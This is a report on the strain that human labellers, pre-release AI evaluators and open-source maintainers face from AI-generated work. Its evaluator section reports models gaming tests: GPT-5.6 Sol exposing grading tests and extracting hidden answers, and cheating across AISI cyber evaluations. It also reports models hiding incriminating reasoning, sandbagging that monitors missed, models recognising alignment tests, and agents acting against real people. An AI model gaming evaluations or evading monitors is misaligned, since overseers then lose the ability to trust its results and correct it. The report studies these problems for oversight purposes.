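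The best evidence on how people check AI labels comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,784 participants each checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted errors, so they knew which figures were wrong. Participants who spent longer on the task were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, even after adjustment for other differences between them. But participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

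The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. If models stop making obvious mistakes, most of the remaining ones may be of this harder kind, and people with little training would miss most of them.

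Extra effort and extra pay had smaller effects. Some participants had to correct any AI figure they rejected. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best or that the £0.75 bonus was too small. If people already try hard, hiring specialists will probably improve labels more than paying the same people extra, though the experiment didn't test specialists.

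The raters probably missed more factual errors after Google's contractor halved the time limit, since they had less time to look for them. Nobody seems to have compared ratings from before and after the change, so the size of any increase is unknown.

### When people see the model's answer first

A person who sees a model's label before choosing one tends to choose the same label, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community discussions about health and vaccines, picking from a list of 20 themes. Some saw GPT-4's suggestions first and others saw none.

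Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, but annotators felt more confident.

Experts also anchor on a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

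Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels got worse, because themes in a conversation are partly a matter of interpretation and the model's suggestions may have included some that people had overlooked. The problem is clearer when a developer uses the labels to test the same model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

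Google's statement that its ratings measure its systems without directly changing its models is only partly reassuring, because a developer who relies on inflated scores could release a model with faults that independent raters would have found. Time pressure may make this worse, since Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide.

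### Raters who let AI do the rating

Some data workers use a chatbot to do their work, so developers paying for human judgment get chatbot output instead. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three OpenAI contractors. Two said people had lost their jobs for this, and one admitted doing it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Other contractors look for signs of chatbot use, such as repeated words and very fast work, but they are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to their instructions.

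Estimates of how often this happens vary widely:

- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 408 people's ChatGPT histories with their work on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for research. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.
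- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI-written ones.

The Prolific study observed chatbot use directly, so it is the most reliable of the three for that site, although it would have missed help from chatbots other than ChatGPT. The rate of chatbot use clearly depends a lot on the site. None of these figures covers the commercial firms that train the largest models, whose workers have different contracts and reasons to cheat.

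Sehgal and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether overload leads workers to use chatbots. Workers who completed more studies in a day were no more likely to use ChatGPT, but workers used it more often in longer studies. These workers choose their own studies, so they may not behave like raters with a 15-minute limit.

AI use is hard to detect in ratings because a choice, a score or an exact answer has no writing style to reveal it. About half of the AI-assisted submissions included one of these. Clients paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions visibly banned AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed text they suspected was AI-written, 13.6% included it in their data without any special treatment.

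Countermeasures can make the data worse, as happened when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. Excluding the heaviest users might work better. Among the Prolific workers, removing the top 5% would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

### Where AI labels help

Using AI for labelling is sometimes justified. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and others in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text. On tasks like that, replacing human labels could improve the data and free people for harder items. Model suggestions can also save time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people took an average of 146 seconds to label videos with suggestions and 190 without, a 23% reduction across 180 sessions.

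Agreement between AI raters is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, a second model, Llama, had an agreement score of 0.44 with human labels but 0.62 with GPT-4's. The models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a developer who used one to check the other would have overestimated how well the models matched human judgment.

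Having people label items before they see the model's labels can prevent much of the anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* used this order, and the model then caught clues that people had missed. For example, an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. This order can raise accuracy, but it doesn't save any of the initial work because people still label every item. An option that takes less work is to show people the model's labels for most items and have them label a random sample without seeing any. Comparing the two sets would show how much the model's labels influence people.

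## Evaluators who test AI models before release

Evaluators test a nearly finished AI model to help its developer decide whether it is safe to release. Some work for the developer, others for governments or independent organizations. They measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and look for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or ignoring restrictions. Figures on evaluators' hours or caseloads don't seem to be public, so the evidence on their workload comes from release dates, testing times and what happened to the tests.

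### From building a test to signing off

Evaluators start by building tests, which range from lists of questions to simulated company networks that a model has to break into. They run the model on each test, often several times because results vary. They then read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, to find out how it got its results. After that, somebody has to judge how much risk the results imply, and somebody has to approve the release.

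| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Write hostile prompts | Design realistic environments and decide what counts as dangerous |
| Running tests | Nearly all of it | Set up the environment, limit the computing and stop runs that go wrong |
| Reading transcripts | Flag suspicious passages | Check the flags and decide whether the model cheated |
| Judging risk | Supply summaries and scores | Weigh the evidence against a threshold |
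| Signing off | Nothing | Approve, delay or refuse the release |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's tests and safeguards, shows how far automation has gone. Attacker models wrote the prompts that OpenAI used to check whether users could talk GPT-6 Astra into helping with violence, biological weapons or hacking. Other attacker models held whole conversations with it and adapted to its answers. OpenAI also ran the model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. One person spending five minutes on the record of each task would need 4,500 hours to read them all, which is more than two years of full-time work.

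Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

### How long testers get

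In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing and also described the testing as less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers were given six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and that one current tester called the new approach "reckless".

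When another reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated framework. According to The Decoder, the framework provided for faster model updates by relying on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. This is a reasonable plan for the steps that machines can do, such as running thousands of prompts overnight, but it doesn't reduce the time a person needs to understand a surprising result, which can take a week.

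The time outside testers get doesn't seem to have shrunk steadily since then. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, says it got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Those four days covered one test, so AISI may have had the model for longer. Across the industry, outside testers have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

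Four days is tight for a test like this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so the 12 runs would have needed about a week if AISI had done them one after another. Evaluators can run them side by side, but when each attempt takes most of a day, they have few chances to look at a result, change the setup and try again. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was slower, with a median run of 42.6 hours.

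OpenAI's main releases in 2026 came roughly every two to three months. AISI published its results on GPT-5.5 around the start of May. GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July, according to Forkast. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The intervals didn't clearly get shorter during the year.

The number of launches understates the work, though. The three generations from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 included at least eight models, and OpenAI added two of them to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the Pro version at all, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested it. Testers who work with several developers also face overlapping launches. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 within months of Claude Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI noted.

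### Eight months of outgrown cyber tests

AISI's cyber tests are the best-documented case of models improving faster than evaluators can build new tests. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack through many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed the range for the first time. By December, two models had beaten a much harder range in every run they finished.

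| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
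| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a range can become too easy between releases as well.

In April, AISI wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy for the best models to show which was better. By May, its collection of shorter tasks was also nearly too easy for this purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that only six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

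To keep that collection usable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it also understates what they can do, as AISI acknowledges. Evaluators therefore need a different test to find out how dangerous a model is.

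AISI intended Zero Energy to be hard enough to measure further improvement in the strongest models. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

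The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that public users wouldn't get the same performance. Still, the range was hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier, never solved it.

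It is hard to build a test that lasts because models improve quickly, even while the test is being built. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it slightly more than doubles during the five months it takes to build a range. To stay out of reach for another year, the range would have to be about 12 times longer than the tasks models could complete when work on it began. Under AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would have to be about four times longer. These factors are only illustrative, since the estimates come from narrower tasks than a full range. But a range 12 times longer would probably also take more time to build, and measuring how long a person needs to complete it would mean paying experts to work on it for days or weeks. AISI already has few human completion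 times for its six longest tasks.

A test that models have outgrown can still be useful for deciding what to do about a model. The Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its Critical threshold for cyber ability. The two models also still differ in time and cost, with a median run costing $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But if a future model got a perfect score, its success rate wouldn't show whether it was slightly or vastly better than these.

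Some tests are further from being fully solved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, used a set of challenges based on real software and hardware. It found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, which suggests that people aren't very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

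### When testers can't settle on a result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case in which problems with testing changed what evaluators could conclude. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests used for grading. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

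The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others and couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but outside evaluations are valuable mainly because they don't depend on the developer's own numbers, and this evaluation partly depended on OpenAI's.

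METR blamed its tasks rather than a lack of time. They were too short for the model and had flaws it could exploit, so each result took more interpretation. This kind of intensification, in which each item gets harder, isn't limited to METR. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can no longer trust a score until a person or a tool has worked out how the model got it.

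The evidence that shorter testing has caused harm is weaker. The people who spoke to the Financial Times had direct knowledge of the testing, and their concern is plausible. But nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI's testers missed a particular danger because they had only days to look for it.

### Setup errors and tests near 100%

OpenAI corrected parts of its GPT-6 Astra card after the launch. Six days later, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that finding no failures in them doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Thirteen days after that, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. Making these changes before launch probably wouldn't have altered the decision to release the model, but readers had the wrong health scores for almost three weeks.

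AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and still made a setup error, so haste doesn't explain all such errors. Complicated tests are easy to get wrong, and more time helps only if someone uses it to check the setup.

Safety tests, like capability tests, can become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent, because recent models did too well on them. On a newer test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and on a related test it scored 99.99%. At 99.99%, grading errors can outnumber real failures. An automatic grader that wrongly fails one good answer in a thousand would produce about ten false failures for every real one.

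Automated monitoring also becomes harder to interpret as models change. In the simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests suggest that its behaviour did improve, but OpenAI also found that it puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitors also failed to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, when researchers pushed the model to do it, though this doesn't mean that it hides its abilities in ordinary tests. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

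Figures on whether models recognize tests are also ambiguous. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model's results are more trustworthy if it recognizes tests less often, but less trustworthy if it recognizes them as often and doesn't write this down.

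METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch problems and that the company would report them. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether the models had improved or were hiding their misbehaviour, and METR says a traditional test before release can't provide that access.

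### What automated evaluation does better

Despite these problems, automation has made some parts of evaluation stronger. No team of people could have worked through 54,000 simulated tasks before a launch. If a monitor flags 1% of them and each flag takes 20 minutes to check, a person needs 180 hours instead of 4,500. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, many of OpenAI's observations of misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 came from a similar method called deployment simulation, which samples from real use.

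AI can also make tests more varied. In one set of hostile prompts for GPT-6 Astra, half came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Astra therefore couldn't do well just by learning the patterns in one attacker's prompts. This partly addresses shared blind spots, although both attackers may still miss the same kinds of attack.

AI can also help with reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't sandbagging. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Another AISI tool stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, so that computing time goes to tests whose results are still uncertain.

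Evaluators can measure how often such tools miss things, much as a company could plant faults to test its code reviewers. AISI ran an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. METR attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, to find out what those systems miss. Such work is a better guide to the quality of evaluation than the number of tests a developer ran.

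Testing also doesn't have to be tied to a launch. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment than tests of one model at release. They can run on the evaluators' schedule, and they cover models that staff already use. For example, OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August 2026 and had it working on a famous mathematics problem four days later, so a test just before release would have come too late to affect that use.

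Automation therefore seems to help more with running tests and searching the results than with deciding what to test, whether a trick counts as cheating, and how much risk is acceptable. Those decisions get harder as models improve.

### Making the release wait

A developer can ease the pressure on evaluators by making the release depend on their work instead of fitting their work into a launch schedule. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

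OpenAI introduced safety cases and stage reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A model must pass one stage review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

The simplest safety case argues that a model cannot do something dangerous. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. Evaluators support the argument with tests that the model fails. Once the model passes them, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards, monitoring and security will prevent harm. Each of those claims needs its own tests, and a weakness in one may undermine the others. The people who review safety cases therefore have a harder job once models pass the original tests, even if the number of models stays the same.

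Stage reviews should still help, because they cause a visible delay when testing is unfinished. But the delay also means that a useful model, or a safer replacement for an older one, arrives later.

These reviews protect only the evaluators whose work the developer has agreed to wait for. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an August incident in which agents acted against real people and organizations. It resumed most testing around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause seems to have been in effect on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had released at the Critical level for cyber ability. AISI published its Zero Energy results for that model almost three months after the launch.

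METR has no power to delay a release either. OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

A required review inside OpenAI can still be rushed, particularly when an expensive launch is waiting for it. Under the April 2025 framework, management could reject the advisory group's recommendations, and the company could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could show that the new reviews have real force by publishing how long reviewers had for each model, what they asked for and how often they delayed a release.

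## Software maintainers who receive AI-found security flaws

A model that can break into a test network can also find security flaws in ordinary software. Maintainers, the people who look after and repair a program, then have to deal with what the model finds. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and many of its maintainers are volunteers.

The best-documented example is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers use it or its companion library, libcurl, and its developers estimate that it has 20 to 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full-time since 2019. He writes in unusual detail about the reports the project receives, so nearly all the public figures on curl's workload come from him.

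### From discovery to installation

Someone first has to find a flaw and report it to the project, which then triages the report. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen the report, and the team then investigates and either accepts it or explains why not. If the flaw is real, the team writes a fix, works out which versions are affected, writes an advisory for users, and gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The fix then goes out in a new release, which users have to install.

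AI has mainly sped up the discovery of flaws. It also helps reporters write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, which makes triage easier. The later stages still depend mostly on people. For example, curl (2026) credits Anthropic with finding a flaw that let a malicious server make curl send out memory it shouldn't, and the developer Stefan Eissing with fixing it.

Maintainers have little control over whether their fixes get installed. IT staff at a large US power infrastructure company once asked curl's developers to update an old copy of libcurl that their security scanner had flagged. Stenberg told them he couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications install their own copies and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it.

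### The false reports

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. Over almost seven years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. At first, more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blames the drop on reports written by AI, careless human reporters and people who seemed keener to find fault than to help.

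A plausible false report takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one. In December 2023 someone reported that curl's code for WebSocket, a type of two-way connection, could write past the end of a block of memory. The report was well written and proposed a fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the problem, then asked the reporter where it was. The reporter replied with several invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

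Two years later this had become routine. In one week, curl got twelve reports through HackerOne, a site for submitting vulnerabilities, and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. The next week it got nine, and one was real. The longest was 736 lines, he noted in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*.

The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. A few weeks later, far fewer reports were coming in, but Stenberg couldn't tell how much of the drop came from ending the bounty because curl had changed platforms at the same time. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a similar rise in reports, so rewards alone don't explain why curl had so many. GitHub was also a poor place to handle reports, partly because curl couldn't publish the ones it rejected.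 The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

Even in the worst period, AI also found real flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described both the many bad reports and AI tools that caught flaws other tools had missed.

### More reports, and better ones

After curl returned to HackerOne, the number of reports doubled again, but about 15% to 16% were now real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. When someone asked online what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

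Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Eighteen arrived within 24 hours on 14 May, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months.

Reports doubled and the share confirmed at least tripled, so there were at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. The releases also show a large increase. The three that came out between June and October 2026 fixed 18, 9 and 22 vulnerabilities, for a total of 49, which is more than half of what the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

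False reports can be filtered out, but real vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, so a filter saves a smaller share of maintainers' time when more reports are real. Suppose, for illustration, that rejecting a report takes 2 hours, while fixing a real vulnerability and writing the advisory takes 20. In 2025, 100 reports with 5 real vulnerabilities would have taken 290 hours, and a perfect filter for the other 95 would have saved 190 hours, or about two-thirds. With 200 reports, of which 30 are real, the total rises to 940 hours and the filter saves 340, or just over a third. Even that overstates the saving, because about 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs that somebody still had to fix.

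Ending payments or banning dishonest reporters can reduce the work caused by false reports, but has little effect on the work caused by true ones. A project with too many true reports needs more people who can repair the code, less work per repair, or a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

The security team had seven experienced maintainers when it still received only three or four reports a week. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports and working longer than his usual 50 hours a week. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. The team tried to fix flaws as fast as they arrived, because a growing list of possible security problems was stressful in itself.

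### A month without reports

In June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would handle no vulnerability reports in July except for customers with paid support contracts. The next release would come two weeks later than planned.

The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed delayed pull requests, improved the documentation and took time off. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed him a vulnerability report anyway, which he ignored. He didn't yet know whether the pause had given attackers an advantage, but said he would be surprised if it had.

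The pause may have postponed work more than it reduced it. The release that covered July fixed 9 vulnerabilities after ten weeks of development, and the next fixed 22 after six. But better AI tools could also explain the increase, and the flood of reports had continued through July on other security teams Stenberg belonged to.

By October all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded, so the project changed its rules again. Since 26 October it has asked reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent reports were below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a release fixes them, which Stenberg calls "unfortunate" but unavoidable. This is probably the clearest case at curl of overload leading maintainers to accept a security risk, although they limited it to the less serious flaws.

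The project has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It can't simply dismiss them all, because the CVE system lets reporters appeal, and someone else may then issue the number. A large batch from Anthropic soon tested the new standard. The company's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects which sign up for it, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November:

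| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one was dangerously wrong, because its suggested change would have created the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 findings described real problems, so a filter for false reports would have removed very few. Many were problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if it keeps sending such trivial findings.

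### Thousands of flaws without a known patch

In April 2026, Anthropic started a much bigger search, Project Glasswing. It gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May.

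Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. External security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, about 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

Even when a high share of findings is confirmed, a project's maintainers may disagree about which ones matter. When someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl in May, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl already documents and one was an ordinary bug.

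Few of the flaws Anthropic reported elsewhere have a known fix. The figures for 2 November come from the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its disclosures:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

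Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. In May it gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason now explains much less. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 other flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw.

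Some of those 967 may not need a patch, because by May Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 findings that no person had checked. The maintainers had asked to receive them directly. Others may have patches that Anthropic missed. But unless one of these explanations accounts for most of the 967, the maintainers of hundreds of projects have known about flaws for months without fixing them.

Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates repair time because it leaves out slow repairs that are still unfinished. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch.

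The security expert Bruce Schneier found the lack of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details, and rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Stenberg also thought the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. This criticism is fair, especially since Anthropic benefits when people think its model is powerful. But the bottleneck doesn't seem to depend on any one model, since reports to curl multiplied while researchers were using many different tools.

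### The backlog at the national database

After a project publishes a flaw, other organizations have to work out whether it affects them. Many rely on the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and security scanners use this information to find vulnerable software.

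The database fell behind in early 2024, before AI tools were producing many good reports, so AI didn't start the backlog. According to NIST, submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. It still lists the others but doesn't routinely analyse them, and it took most of the old backlog off its schedule.

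This is a reasonable way to spend limited attention if the priorities match the danger. It puts organizations that use software outside those categories at a disadvantage, because an entry without a score or a product list is easier to overlook. Projects like curl publish their own severity levels but depend on others for scores on the standard numerical scale, because Stenberg doesn't think a project can produce meaningful ones.

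### Has software become less safe?

AI usually finds flaws that already existed, so a longer list of known flaws doesn't by itself mean that software has become more dangerous. Fixing even some of them helps. But attackers can use the same tools, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make flaws cheaper and faster to exploit.

Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a year. They find about 10. If AI triples their chance and maintainers fix 300 flaws, attackers find about 21 of the remaining 700. Maintainers would have to fix two-thirds of the original flaws to keep the number found at 10. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows how users can face more attacks even as maintainers fix flaws.

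Publishing a fix can also show people where to look for flaws. As soon as curl announces a set of flaws, researchers give the fixes to AI models and search for similar mistakes. Attackers could do the same, and then target users who haven't installed the update. Delays in installing updates therefore become more dangerous as flaws are found faster, even if maintainers do everything right.

None of this establishes that overload has caused more successful attacks. Neither Stenberg's accounts nor Anthropic's figures link a particular attack to a report that was waiting for a maintainer. The best evidence of harm is the number of known flaws without a patch, but that number measures only exposure to attack.

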